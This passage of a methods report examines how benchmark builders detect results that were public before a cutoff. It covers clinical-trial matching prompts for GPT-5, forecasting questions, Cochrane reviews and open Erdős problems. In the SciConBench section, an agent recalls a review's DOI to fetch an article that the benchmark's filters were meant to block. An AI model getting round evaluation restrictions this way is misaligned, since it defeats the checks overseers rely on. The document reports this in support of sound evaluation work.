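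Other sources need separate searches. When a regulator approves a drug, it may post a detailed review of the trials on its website, sometimes with results that no journal has published. Press releases and company accounts are on company websites and in financial databases. PubMed includes some foreign-language journals, usually with an English abstract, but leaves out many others, so a builder checking Chinese trials could also search a Chinese database such as CNKI. Bashir and colleagues left out studies that matched trials to conference abstracts, company documents or regulators' files, so the studies they reviewed do not show how many results are in these places.

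### Online dates, print dates and late records

A paper's database record often has more than one date. Many journals put an article online weeks or months before they print it in an issue, and PubMed can record both dates. Suppose an article about a trial appears online on 20 January 2025 and in print in the March issue. If the cutoff is 31 January, software that uses the print date will miss that the result was already public.

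The California reviewers used the earliest date from three sources: their own reading of the article, PubMed's print and online dates, and Unpaywall, a database of free copies of papers. Wang and colleagues take dates directly from the databases but do not say which one they use when a paper has several.

Taking the earliest date can also cause errors. If a journal publishes its January issue in mid-February and the record gives only the issue date, the paper will appear to predate a cutoff that falls between the two. PubMed also stores the date it created each record, which can settle some of these cases. As with a crawl timestamp, a creation date before the cutoff is good evidence that the article was already public, but a later date is only weak evidence that it wasn't.

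Preprints can bring the first public date forward by much more. Salholz-Hillel and colleagues posted their own study on medRxiv on 27 August 2021, and it appeared in the June 2022 issue of *Clinical Trials*. If it had reported a drug trial, a builder who checked only the journal's issue date would have dated the result about nine months too late. Searching preprint servers for the registration number finds the preprint only if it includes that number, so the builder should also follow any link from the journal article to its preprint.

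A search run soon after the cutoff can miss papers because of delays in the databases. A paper published in late May may be in PubMed by early September but still lack a registration number in the Secondary Source ID field, because staff add some numbers by hand. If the abstract doesn't include the number either, a PubMed lookup won't find the paper. The free copy in PMC may appear even later. These delays are more likely to affect CT Open's live challenges than its two retrospective test sets, whose cutoffs were further in the past when Wang and colleagues released them. The organisers could repeat the lookup a year after each challenge, remove any trial whose result was public before the cutoff, and recalculate the scores.

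## Deciding whether a document reports this item's result

CT Open's date check keeps the pages and papers that seem to predate the cutoff. Many of them are about other trials of the same drug, or describe the right trial without saying how it turned out. GPT-5 therefore checks whether each document is about this trial and whether it reports any result of the trial. If even one document does both, CT Open excludes the trial.

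### One question at a time

Wang and colleagues put the questions in separate prompts. For the *matching question*, GPT-5 receives the trial's registry record and the document's text. It lists the identifiers, treatments, study design, sponsors, phase, locations and number of patients for both, then answers yes if the document describes the same trial or a part of it. A document may mention several trials, so GPT-5 has to compare each one with the record. If the answer is yes, GPT-5 receives the record and text again with the *results question* and looks for any indication of how the trial went. It also copies out what it found so that a builder can check a yes answer quickly.

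Asking GPT-5 separately whether a page describes the right trial and whether it reports that trial's result helps with pages that describe the right trial but give only another trial's result. For example, if the item is about X-301 and a page about X-301 gives only X-201's result in a sidebar, GPT-5 should answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

The drawback is that GPT-5 has to recognise a real early report twice. If it recognises 95% of such reports at each step and its errors are independent, only about 90% pass both. Wang and colleagues do not report GPT-5's accuracy on either question.

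### Hiding the trial's dates

Wang and colleagues delete all date fields from the registry record before asking GPT-5 whether a document reports the item's result, as they do in the LLM search. Otherwise, a late completion date could lead GPT-5 to reject a genuine early report.

But dates also help to tell trials apart, and human reviewers use them. For *A systematic review of outcomes reported in randomized controlled trials*, which covers dislocated kneecaps, reviewers linked reports of the same trial by comparing authors, locations, recruitment periods, registration and funding details, participants, treatments and outcomes. When they were still unsure, they emailed the investigators, but only two of the 11 replied. CT Open doesn't give GPT-5 the trial's recruitment period, and its list of fields to compare also leaves out the outcome measures. A builder could give GPT-5 the start date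 and hide only the later dates. The start date helps to distinguish an old trial from a new one and gives no reason to doubt an interim result.

### What has to match

The matching prompt is strict about some fields but lenient where a page might report only part of a trial, such as one arm or one hospital's patients.

| Field | Acceptable on the page | Reason to reject the page |
|---|---|---|
| Registration number | No number | A different NCT number |
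| Other study codes | No code, or one in another format | A different code in the same format, such as SPX-017 for SPX-011 |
| Treatment | Fewer drugs or arms | Extra or different drugs, or another dose, delivery method or control |
| Study design | The same design | A different design, such as different blinding |
| Sponsors and investigators | Some overlap | No overlap at all |
| Eligibility | The same criteria | Very different criteria, or even one patient who does not fit them |
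| Number of patients | Fewer, if they could be one group in the trial | Many more |
| Phase | A slightly different label, such as phase 3 for phase 2/3 | A clearly different phase, such as phase 1 for phase 2/3 |
| Location | One of the trial's several sites | Several sites when the trial has only one |

The prompt has a rule that GPT-5 should answer yes if another study code matches exactly, but it lacks the obvious equivalent for the registration number. GPT-5 will presumably treat a matching number as strong evidence. Still, if a page has the right number but the wrong blinding, the only explicit rule that applies is the one for rejecting it.

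### Two trials that are hard to tell apart

One of CT Open's published example questions is about FIBRONEER-ILD, a trial of the drug nerandomilast in people with progressive scarring of the lungs. On 10 February 2025, ten days after the Winter 2025 cutoff, the sponsor, Boehringer Ingelheim, announced that the trial had met its primary endpoint (Samedan, *Boehringer’s nerandomilast meets primary endpoint in Phase III study FIBRONEER-ILD*, 2025). The company had already reported success in a sister trial, FIBRONEER-IPF, in September 2024, which Deswal (2024) covered in *Boehringer seeks approval for lung fibrosis drug following Phase III win*. A search for earlier FIBRONEER-ILD results could easily turn up Deswal's article, and GPT-5 would have to reject it because it covers the sister trial's result.

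| Field | FIBRONEER-ILD (the item) | FIBRONEER-IPF (the sister trial) | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration number | NCT05321082 | NCT05321069 | No |
| Drug | Nerandomilast | Nerandomilast | Yes |
| Sponsor | Boehringer Ingelheim | Boehringer Ingelheim | Yes |
| Phase | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| Number of patients | 1,178 | 1,177 | Yes |
| Primary outcome measure | Change in lung capacity at week 52 | Change in lung capacity at week 52 | Yes, but not on the prompt's list |
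| Eligibility | Progressive lung fibrosis other than idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which has no known cause | No |

The sister trial's enrolment figure comes from the medical news site AJMC (2025). The two trials are too close in size to tell apart by number of patients.

Deswal's article gives the sister trial's registration number, so GPT-5 can reject the article for that reason alone. If a page gives neither the number nor the trial's name, the disease is the main way to tell the two trials apart. If a paywall had hidden everything but the headline, the only information available to GPT-5 would have been that a Boehringer drug for "lung fibrosis" had succeeded in phase 3, which fits both trials. FIBRONEER-ILD is in the benchmark, so the pipeline did not remove it by mistake, but this is only one case.

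The same trial also shows that a single sentence can determine whether a document reports a result. Its investigators published a summary of the enrolled patients, with their median age (68) and the share who were men (56%). For this summary, GPT-5 should answer yes to the matching question and no to the results question. A later summary for another conference was also mainly about the enrolled patients, but it added one sentence reporting that the drug had met its primary endpoint, so GPT-5 should answer yes to both questions.

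### Errors the rules invite

The errors described in this part are inferred from the wording of the prompts. Nobody has measured how often GPT-5 makes them, and it may ignore a rule that leads to an absurd answer.

A pooled analysis, which combines the patients of several trials, could cause a miss. Suppose researchers had pooled the two nerandomilast trials before the cutoff and found that the drug slowed the loss of lung function across all 2,355 patients. This would reveal a lot about FIBRONEER-ILD, but two rules would favor rejecting the paper, because the pooled group would be twice the size of that trial and half of the group would have the disease that the trial excludes. GPT-5 might still answer yes to the matching question if the paper described FIBRONEER-ILD separately.

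The pooled paper could then fail the results question. Under that prompt, GPT-5 must answer no if "all results in the webpage are not generated from this specific given trial". Wang and colleagues probably meant that none of the results come from the trial, but the phrase could also mean that some of them do not. On the second reading, GPT-5 would reject every pooled analysis and any press release that gives the results of two trials.

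Reporting mistakes can also lead to misses. If a journalist calls a double-blind trial "open-label", meaning that everyone knew who received the drug, GPT-5 must reject the article under the rule on study design. Even a correct report can seem to conflict with the registry. ClinicalTrials.gov counts how many groups of people don't know who receives which treatment, so its record may use "quadruple" where the journal article uses "double-blind". If a small company sells its drug and the buyer announces the result, the press release may name only the buyer while the registry record still lists the seller as the sponsor.

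A builder could prevent many of these misses by letting a matching registration number or unique trial name outweigh a conflict in any other field. This would admit some pages that mention the trial only in passing, but the results question should remove most of them.

The rules can also produce false positives. Companies often run two nearly identical phase 3 trials at the same time to show that a result can be replicated. The drug, dose, design, sponsor, eligibility criteria and size can all be the same. If a report on one trial leaves out its name, number and locations, the report matches the other trial equally well, and GPT-5 has no basis for rejecting it when checking the other trial.

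Extension studies can also cause false matches. Patients who finish a trial may continue on the drug in a new study with its own registration number. A report on the extension then describes the same drug and sponsor and a smaller group of patients, all of whom met the original trial's criteria. Unless the report gives the new number or mentions a different design, GPT-5 may treat it as a report on a subset of the original trial's patients. If the extension's early findings come out before the original trial's result, that mistake causes the check to wrongly remove the original trial.

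### Measured accuracy

Older software that ranks papers by their similarity to a trial's registry record narrowed the search but often didn't identify the right paper. In *Unreported links between trial registrations and published articles* (2017), such software ranked the correct paper first out of 276,307 for 40% of trials and in the top 50 for 83%.

Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test of matching in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*. They gave language models a report of a trial and two other papers on the same kind of treatment, one from the same trial and one from a different trial, and asked which was independent. GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3-4B were right in all ten attempts on each of three such sets. Two other small models, from Google and Meta, were right only half the time, no better than guessing. The test was small, with only three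 sets, and the models also saw the available source identifiers, so they may have compared numbers instead of descriptions.

Krishna and colleagues then asked GPT-5.5 to judge how well the evidence in the same three sets supported a medical claim. In all 15 attempts, it counted the second paper from the same trial as independent support. On each of two further sets, it made this mistake in four of five attempts, but in none after the researchers told it to group the papers by trial. A model may therefore distinguish trials well when that is its only task but poorly when it is part of a larger one. This supports CT Open's use of a separate matching question. It is also a reason to be wary of pages from the LLM search, which uses a single prompt for matching, dating and summarising.

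Language models are also good at matching records in other fields. In *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026), the best models reached an F1 score of 98–99% at judging whether two sanctions records referred to the same entity, compared with 91% for a rule-based system. But as with misdated pages, small error rates add up when a drug has many pages. If GPT-5 wrongly accepted 1% of pages that report sister trials' results, 50 such pages would give a 39% chance of removing a clean trial, assuming independent errors. The real figure is probably lower, because many pages will repeat the same press release and GPT-5 will tend to judge them alike.

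Two studies test skills similar to judging whether a document reports an item's result. In *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases*, a GPT model screened 6,377 PubMed records for primary reports of randomised trials. It found all 210 but also selected 870 other papers, so about four in five of its selections were wrong. A contamination check with these error rates would miss very little but would throw out many clean trials.

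*Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* tested whether models could classify 250 cancer trials as positive or negative. OpenAI's o1 had an F1 score of 0.93 when given only the abstract's conclusions, and 0.98 when also given the methods and results. The models can evidently interpret a result when the text reports one. However, every abstract reported a finished trial, so the study doesn't measure how often a model wrongly finds a result in a document that reports none.

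A builder could test CT Open's two prompts with little effort, because papers that print their registration number already identify the right trial. The builder could blank out the number, pair each paper with its own trial and with a sister trial, and count GPT-5's mistakes. Adding protocols and descriptions of enrolled patients would also test the question about results.

### How much counts as a result

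CT Open defines a result broadly, including interim and subgroup findings, so one early sentence about one outcome measure is enough to remove the trial and all its questions.

The prompts differ slightly on safety. The LLM search prompts include signs of efficacy or safety, but the prompt for the results question covers only success, failure and signs of success. An early report showing only that patients tolerated the drug well would therefore lead to the trial's removal if a search model found it, but might not if it turned up only in the keyword search.

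A broad definition of a result can exclude trials whose main result is still unknown. For example, companies often announce that an independent committee has reviewed a trial's data so far and recommends continuing. GPT-5 could interpret this as a sign of safety, although a forecaster learns little from it about whether the drug works. Long trials have more of these reviews, so they are more likely to be excluded.

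A narrower test would remove a question only if an earlier document reports that question's own outcome measure. CT Open's question about FIBRONEER-ILD asks whether either dose met a secondary endpoint, the time until a patient had an acute worsening, went to hospital with breathing problems or died. When Boehringer announced the sister trial's success in September 2024, it reported the primary endpoint but not yet the secondary ones (AJMC, 2024). If it had made the same kind of announcement about FIBRONEER-ILD before the cutoff, CT Open would have dropped the trial, but the narrower test would have kept this question because its answer would not yet have been public.

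The narrower test would keep many questions. In Summer 2025, 65% of the questions are about secondary outcome measures, and each trial has 3.6 questions on average. But an announcement of the primary result still gives a clue about the questions it keeps, because a drug that meets its primary endpoint is more likely to meet the others. Suppose the answer is yes for 60% of secondary questions overall, and for 80% in trials with a successful primary endpoint. On questions from those successful trials, a forecaster who has read the announcement can say yes more confidently than one who hasn't and must allow for a failed trial. The clue can also mislead. In FIBRONEER-ILD, the drug met the primary endpoint, but neither dose met the secondary one.

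Language models can probably apply the narrower test if the earlier document is specific enough. *An automated approach to improve clinical trial registration* used them to compare trials' registered outcome measures with those in their posted results. The models found 97% of the changes, and 95% of the changes they flagged were real. The comparison cost $0.13 to $1.80 per trial. Press releases are harder to compare, since they may report only that a drug met its "key secondary endpoints".

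CT Open already has most of the software needed to find questions that were answered before the cutoff. To write the answer key, GPT-5.4 checks whether results reported after the cutoff support an answer to each question. A physician-scientist reviewed 100 of these answers and found 99 accurate. The builder could run the same check on documents from before the cutoff, remove any questions those documents answer, and report scores on the trial's other questions separately.

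### Indirect signals

Some documents reveal a result without stating it. For example, they may report that a company stopped a trial early, that it started a larger trial of the same drug, or that its share price fell. *Automatically Labeling Clinical Trial Outcomes* (Gao, Pradeepkumar and colleagues, 2024) combined such signals with published results to label about 125,000 trials as successes or failures. Its best method had an F1 score of 0.91 against an earlier set of expert labels. The score was only 0.73 against new expert judgements on harder cases, which neither the trial's status nor a reported p-value had settled.

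An early stop alone is poor evidence of a trial's result. Gao and colleagues found about 1,200 trials that the registry listed as terminated although at least one primary outcome was statistically significant. One had stopped because of enrolment problems. A builder who counted every early stop as a failure would therefore discard trials whose result was still unknown, and would sometimes mistake a positive result for a failure.

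CT Open's prompts include no instructions for handling these signals. The results prompt rules out pages that only announce the launch of the trial itself, but doesn't mention pages that announce a later trial of the same drug. GPT-5 could reasonably either treat a new phase 3 trial as a sign that phase 2 succeeded or classify the page as reporting no result.

A workable rule is to count an announcement if the decision it reports depended on the trial's own data. If a committee stops a trial because the interim data show no benefit, the announcement reveals the result. If the sponsor stops because it can't find enough patients, the announcement doesn't show whether the drug works. The announcement of a follow-on trial should count if the company says it is going ahead because of the earlier trial's data. Without such a statement, the launch is weaker evidence, because companies sometimes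 plan or start the next trial before the previous one has finished.

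## Items without a registration number: papers, forecasting questions and open mathematics problems

CT Open can look up each trial by its registration number and compare every page with the registry record. Most other benchmarks have no registration numbers or registry records to use. Their items come from published papers, news events or lists of unsolved mathematics problems, so the builder first has to decide what to search for and what would count as the same result.

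### Published studies

If an item comes from a paper, the builder can start with the paper's publication date. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict the outcomes of experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Experts wrote 405 tasks from papers published after 31 March 2025, and reviewers removed any based on older papers. The papers came from preprint repositories, but a result can appear in a conference talk or doctoral thesis months before the preprint. Sehwag and colleagues do not mention searching for such earlier reports when they describe how they collected the papers.

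The March cutoff was also too early for at least one of the models tested. Claude Opus 4.5 has a training cutoff in August, so it may have learned from papers that appeared between March and then.

BioStudyBench, the benchmark of new biomedical papers, uses a stricter date. Li and colleagues started from 404,019 PubMed records first made public between July and September 2026, and dated each paper by the earliest of its preprint, online and print versions. This rule removed 95 candidates with earlier preprints. To guard against placeholder dates, they also barred the language model that reviewed the candidates from rating a paper higher than "maybe" if its earliest date was exactly 1 January.

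Dating a paper by its earliest version doesn't show that its finding is new. One BioStudyBench task comes from a paper on how common urinary incontinence was in the United States between 2015 and 2020. The paper appeared in August 2026, but it used public data from a government health survey, so another team could have published nearly the same estimate years earlier.

The instructions address part of this problem by telling the reviewing model to mark a finding as easy to recall if the abstract cites an earlier study that had results in the same direction, or if the organisation that collected the data has already published the figure in its own report. However, the model works from the paper's PubMed record, and Li and colleagues describe no web search at this step, so it can miss an earlier study that the abstract doesn't cite. Models could also guess many of the findings from the question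 alone, which no search for earlier reports can prevent.

A builder can avoid most of the search by using results that nobody has published. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes 16 of its 116 tasks from unpublished experiments that the team carried out with partner laboratories, and the other 100 from 85 papers that Nature Portfolio journals put online between January 2025 and August 2026. However, someone else may already have published an equivalent of an unpublished experiment. For example, one of the 16 tasks asks agents to rank ten solvents by how well a solution of a common lithium salt in each conducts electricity, and battery researchers may well have measured some of the same solutions before.

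### Reviews that repeat an old conclusion

A systematic review collects the studies on a medical question and draws an overall conclusion. Cochrane, a leading publisher of such reviews, updates its reviews as new evidence arrives, so a recently dated review may repeat a conclusion that has been public for years.

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) introduced SciConBench, which tests whether agents can reach the same conclusions as Cochrane reviews. From 9,107 reviews, Jung and colleagues selected the 268 published after the end of January 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models in their main experiment. They conclude that none of these models could have seen the reviews in training. But they note that Cochrane reassesses the evidence about every two years and that most conclusions stay the same. Even if a model never saw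 the new text, it could have learned the right answer from an earlier version.

SciConBench also filters what agents find. It blocks search results that come from Cochrane's website, have "cochrane" or the review's title in their own title, or date from after the review's publication. Jung and colleagues checked 150 search results and pages by hand and found that the filters caught about 97% of the leaks, including every copy of the reviews themselves. An earlier version of a review can still get through if another website hosts it under a different title, because the date rule blocks only later material. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, produced a review's DOI without looking it up and used it to fetch the article from a database. Jung and colleagues then blocked that route.

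Gumus (2026), in *EvidenceAgentBench*, looked up the earlier versions. This benchmark has 65 questions from 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026, and each question has a label for what the earlier version concluded:

| Earlier version of the review | Questions | What an agent gains from it |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusion | 18 | The right answer |
| Different conclusion | 11 | A wrong answer |
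| Not comparable | 5 | Unclear |
| None | 31 | Nothing |

CT Open's rule would remove the 18 questions with an unchanged conclusion. Gumus keeps them and reports their scores separately. All four agents scored 0.03 to 0.15 higher on them than on questions with no earlier version, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agents may have remembered or found the earlier versions, but long-settled questions may also be easier to answer. The 11 questions with a changed conclusion are among the most useful in the set, because an agent that repeats the earlier conclusion gets them wrong.

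For 40 of the questions, Gumus also ran a test that hid the review and limited the agents to records published before the review's authors last searched the literature. SciConBench allows anything published up to the day of the review. The earlier limit is safer because other articles with the same pooled results can appear between the two dates. Gumus warns that such an article could also predate the literature search, so this limit doesn't stop every leak.

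### Forecasting questions made from news articles

A builder can produce forecasting questions in bulk by having a language model read news articles and write questions that the articles answer. But newspapers sometimes report events late. Suppose an article from July 2025 describes an appointment that a company announced in March. If the builder dates the question by the article, a forecaster with a June cutoff will be asked to predict something that had already been public for three months.

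In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used this method to create about 52,000 questions for training a forecasting model. One example asks which country will host COP30, the United Nations climate conference of November 2025. The answer, Brazil, had been official since December 2023. Their selection rules imply that the source article appeared after 1 January 2024, so the answer was already public when the article appeared.

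To guard against articles that report an answer late, Chandak and colleagues had the model that wrote each question also propose a date on which the answer would be known. They used that date or the article's publication date, whichever was earlier. This works only if the model can determine when the answer first became public, and a short article about preparations for a conference may not include the date the organisers chose the host.

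For their test set, they added a web search. They started with 1,000 questions from five news outlets, covering May to August 2025, and narrowed them down in three steps:

1. Grok-4.1-fast, a language model with a search tool, tried to answer each question five times. They kept the 85% that it usually got right.
2. The same model searched for the earliest date on which each question could have been resolved. They kept the 64% with a date after May 2025.
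3. They read the remaining questions themselves and kept 302.

The 64% may refer to either the original 1,000 questions or the 850 left after the first step. The date search removed 210 questions in the first case and 306 in the second, which is more than a fifth of the original set either way.

For about 30% of the questions, the resolution date based on the article was more than a month away from the one Grok found. Such errors matter because Chandak and colleagues let their forecaster read news from up to one month before the resolution date. If that date is two months too late, the news can include the answer. They did not run the Grok search on the training questions because of the cost.

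The date search can err in either direction. Grok may find the answer in a July article and miss the March announcement, because language models often stop searching too soon. It may also pick a date that is too early, for example by treating a plan as a result. Organisers who announce a venue a year in advance could still move the event. In their manual review, Chandak and colleagues rejected questions whose source article reported only a plan for an event after September 2025. By the same reasoning, an announced plan doesn't count as an earlier result, although it makes the answer easy to guess.

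### Forecasting questions from prediction markets

Late reporting is less of a problem with questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events, because someone writes the question before the event. The answer can still become public before the market closes. In *Forecast-Dojo*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) had agents forecast resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, each as of several past dates, using a fixed collection of 18.8 million news articles.

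Market prices offer a check that needs no search, because traders who already know the answer push its price close to 100%. Ye and colleagues removed events for which the market had given the correct outcome an average probability above about 95%, and events whose prices barely moved or moved without direction. These rules cut the training events from 1,965 to 1,777 and the evaluation events from 423 to 378. However, an average can miss an answer that became public late. If the market was uncertain for a month and the answer came out a week before closing, the event passes, even though a forecast from the last few days would test whether a model can read the published answer, not whether it can predict it.

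The next check looks for such leaks in the news collection. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 8 to 14 search queries per event, and the software ran them on all articles dated at least two days before the market closed. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the 15 highest-ranked articles and judged whether they contained enough evidence for an informed forecast and whether any of them gave away the outcome. Ye and colleagues kept an event only if the evidence was sufficient and nothing had leaked:

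| | Before the check | After the check | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training events | 1,777 | 1,338 | 439 (25%) |
| Evaluation events | 378 | 230 | 148 (39%) |

These figures don't show how common leaks were, because Ye and colleagues don't separate them from events with too little evidence.

The check may also miss leaks because the instructions for writing its queries forbid any search for the outcome itself or for reports from after the event. That rule makes sense for judging what evidence a forecaster would have had, but a search for earlier results should look for the outcome directly. The forecasting agents write their own queries and could find an article that the check never retrieved. A second set of queries, such as "X wins the election" for each possible winner, would test for leaks better.

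Forecast-Dojo has an advantage over CT Open because its agents can search only the fixed collection. Its builder therefore doesn't have to rule out reports elsewhere on the web, except those a model may have seen in training. Articles dated too late do no harm here either, because the late date hides them from both the check and the agents. About 41% of the articles may be dated too late, because their dates come from when they were last modified or when Common Crawl copied them.

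### Open mathematics problems

Some benchmarks ask models to solve open mathematics problems. The item's result is a proof or a counterexample, and the builder has to establish that nobody has published one. According to *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of unproved conjectures, the main reason to use such problems is to find out whether AI can advance a field. A secondary advantage is that, if the problems really are unsolved, their solutions cannot leak into training data until someone finds them.

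Many builders take open problems from existing lists. The problems in *Formal Conjectures* (2026) come from sources such as Wikipedia, an encyclopedia of integer sequences, the question-and-answer site MathOverflow and a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. If one of these lists wrongly marks a problem as open, any benchmark that copies the entry can repeat the mistake.

Other builders check the literature themselves or rely on a specialist. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) reviewed the source paper and later literature for each of its 82 problems and found no complete solution. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Thomas Bloom, who curates the Erdős website, picked the problems that seemed hardest and most interesting among those still open. Such problems are probably less likely than obscure ones to have an unnoticed solution, because more specialists have looked for one.

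The Erdős website provides the best evidence of how often a list of open problems includes solved ones. At the end of October 2025, it listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them as open. According to Sawhney and Sellke (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a solution without finding one. They gave GPT-5 a link to each open problem, or a screenshot of it, and asked it to find a solution or significant partial progress. GPT-5 found published solutions to 10 problems and noteworthy partial results for 10 others.

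So roughly one in 70 of the problems listed as open already had a solution in print. The true share is higher if GPT-5 missed any. People had already searched for solutions to all these problems and found none. Some of the solutions were decades old. *Forbidden Sidon subsets of perfect difference sets, featuring a human-assisted proof* (2025) asks whether anyone solved other Erdős problems before Erdős posed them. A builder who searches only papers published after a problem was posed would miss such a solution.

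### The same theorem in other words

Bloom only began assigning the website's problem numbers in 2024, so they don't help mathematicians find older papers. Mathematicians have to guess how a solution was worded or follow long chains of references. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, any of which could contain the answer. GPT-5 Pro found the solution on its first attempt from a screenshot, after people on the website's forum had discussed the problem without finding it.

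Problem 515 shows why a keyword search can miss a published answer. Erdős asked whether, for a function *f* that is defined on the whole complex plane and is not a polynomial, there is a path to infinity along which the integral of |*f*(*z*)|^(−λ) is finite for every positive λ. The paper that answers the question is about integrals of e^(−*F*(*z*)), where *F* is any function in a broad class called subharmonic functions. If *F* is λ times the logarithm of |*f*|, the two expressions are equal, so the paper's more general theorem settles the problem. But the paper mentions neither Erdős nor the problem, and a search engine can't do the substitution. Even after GPT-5 had found the paper, Sawhney and Sellke had to confirm that its definition of "subharmonic" allowed for points where *f* is zero and the logarithm is undefined.

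Sometimes the published theorem is one step short of the answer. Problem 750 is to find a graph with certain properties in which any *m* points include at least (½ − ε)*m* with no links between them, for a small number ε. GPT-5 found a theorem about a similar graph in which any *m* points include (1 − ε)*m* that split into two groups with no links inside either group. It added the argument that the larger group must contain at least half of these points, which is more than enough. The website now counts the paper as partial progress.

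A builder may also find the right paper but miss the result in it. The answer to Problem 1043 is in a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the proof is in an earlier paper in German. Even the reviewer who summarised the 1961 paper for a mathematics database overlooked the remark. A builder who reads only titles and abstracts, or a model that skims, would probably overlook it too.

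Flexible searching also turns up theorems that look the same but aren't. In the same collection, Nikita Zhivotovskiy describes asking GPT-5 what was already known about a new theorem in geometry. It shows that a small set of points can come within a fixed factor of every point in a convex region, in every coordinate. GPT-5 pointed to a paper from 2000 on balancing several goals at once, which uses nearly the same idea under another name. But the number of points in the older result grows with the range of the coordinates, which doesn't happen in the new theorem. A builder who counted the paper as an earlier result would have wrongly excluded a problem that was still open.

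Invented references were rarer than one might expect. Sawhney and Sellke saw none, although GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial progress. GPT-5 Pro did give an invented reference to Timothy Gowers, another contributor. When he complained, it cited a real and highly relevant paper but got the authors wrong.

### Checking again after a model solves the problem

Bloom, Terence Tao and other mathematicians have started to post literature searches that found no solution on the Erdős website. Sawhney and Sellke call such a record a "soft certificate" that the literature probably contains no solution. The record would be more useful if it included the name of the model, the date and the queries, so that others could judge how thorough the search was and repeat it with a newer model.

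A builder should also search again whenever a model solves a problem. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several wrong attempts, it gave a correct proof that the number they wanted was at least about half of what they had expected. They found a construction that matched this bound and thought the result was new. Noga Alon had posted the same bound with an identical proof nearly three years earlier, but GPT-5 had not cited a source. When they later asked GPT-5 Pro for information about the question, its answer cited Alon's paper.

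In the second search, the builder can use the finished proof as well as the problem, and look for the theorem the proof relies on or for the exact bound. This search also takes little work, because only solved problems need it. A forgotten solution doesn't raise any model's score if no model solves the problem. On a benchmark of clinical trials, in contrast, every contaminated item can affect the scores, because every model answers every question. Records of AI successes also need to be checked for earlier solutions. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), which collects papers on problems solved with AI, warns that some of them may overlap with earlier work.

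### How the three kinds of item compare

| Item | What to search for | What counts as the same result | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published study | Title, authors and links between versions | The same finding, in an earlier version or another paper | A talk, or another team's analysis of the same data |
| Forecasting question | The event and each possible outcome | Any report that settles the answer | An announcement older than the news article |
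| Open mathematics problem | The statement, and later the proof | Any theorem from which the answer follows | A solution in another field's vocabulary |

For papers, forecasting questions and open mathematics problems, the main error is probably failing to catch results that were already public. Nobody has directly measured how often this happens, but when builders added further checks, they kept finding items that the first check had missed, such as the 95 papers with earlier preprints and the 10 solved Erdős problems.

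False positives do much less harm when items are plentiful. Chandak and colleagues generated about 745,000 candidate forecasting questions from 248,000 articles, so a builder who works this way can discard every question with a doubtful date. Good open mathematics problems are scarce, and a benchmark may have only a few dozen. Before the builder removes one, a specialist should read each paper that seems to contain a solution, even if the proofs are in German.

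## Measuring how many earlier results slip through

Some contaminated items will probably pass however many searches a builder runs. *Residual contamination* is the share of passing items that are contaminated. To measure it in CT Open, Wang and colleagues searched the subscription database Embase for every trial that had passed the pipeline. For 50 of these trials, a researcher also searched the web by hand.

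### The Embase search

Wang and colleagues searched Embase for every trial that had passed, which avoided sampling error, and found no results from before the cutoff date. But Embase contains journal articles, preprints and conference abstracts, so the search would miss a result that appeared only in a press release or a company's accounts.

Embase has gaps even for conferences. Its conference abstracts go back only to 2009 and are all in English (Elsevier help page, *Which conferences are covered in Embase?*). Elsevier indexes them automatically from the title, abstract and author keywords (help page, *How is Embase indexed?*), so a search is unlikely to find a result that appeared only on the poster. Wang and colleagues, three of whom work for Elsevier, do not describe how they searched Embase. If they searched only by registration number, they would have missed any abstract that omits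 it.

How reassuring the finding is depends on how many of the remaining early results Embase would contain. Suppose that each contaminated trial still in the test sets has the same chance of having its early result in Embase. The table gives the largest number of contaminated trials that would all escape the Embase search at least 5% of the time:

| Chance that an early result is in Embase | Contaminated trials that could remain |
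|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 5% | 58 |
| 2% | 148 |

The true chance is probably low. The pipeline's database lookup had already covered much of the same literature, so most of the early results the pipeline missed are likely to be elsewhere.

The Embase search would have been more informative if it had also covered the trials that the pipeline removed. Suppose Embase contained an early result for 400 of them. The pipeline would then have caught all 400 contaminated trials that Embase could reveal. A pipeline with a sensitivity of 99% would do that only about 2% of the time, so the pipeline's sensitivity to such results would almost certainly be above 99%. If Embase had an early result for only five of the removed trials, finding no misses would be weak evidence of high sensitivity, because a pipeline with a sensitivity of 55% would catch all five about 5% of the time.

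### Fifty trials by hand

For the manual review, Wang and colleagues drew 50 trials at random. A researcher searched Google for each one with hand-written queries and supplemented the searches with GPT-5's web search and Deep Research mode. The researcher examined more than 200 web pages per trial, which could take two to four hours.

The researcher found no earlier result for 49 of the 50 trials. She or he classed the other as ambiguous because its principal investigator had posted a blurred photograph on LinkedIn in 2024 of a poster that seemed to show partial results. The researcher found no other evidence from before the cutoff.

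Wang and colleagues then tested whether the photograph could have helped a model. They checked five models, including o3-mini, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and none could recall the information in it. GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 also failed to find it with web search. When asked to predict the trial's outcome, none of the models referred to the poster in their reasoning.

They also argue that current models learn from text and would not have learned from a photograph. This argument is weak for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which can both interpret images and must have trained on some. The tests are better evidence, although a partly remembered result can shift a forecast without appearing in the model's reasoning. The tests are also of little use for judging live challenges, where entrants may use any source and someone who had seen the poster at the conference could have entered the right answer.

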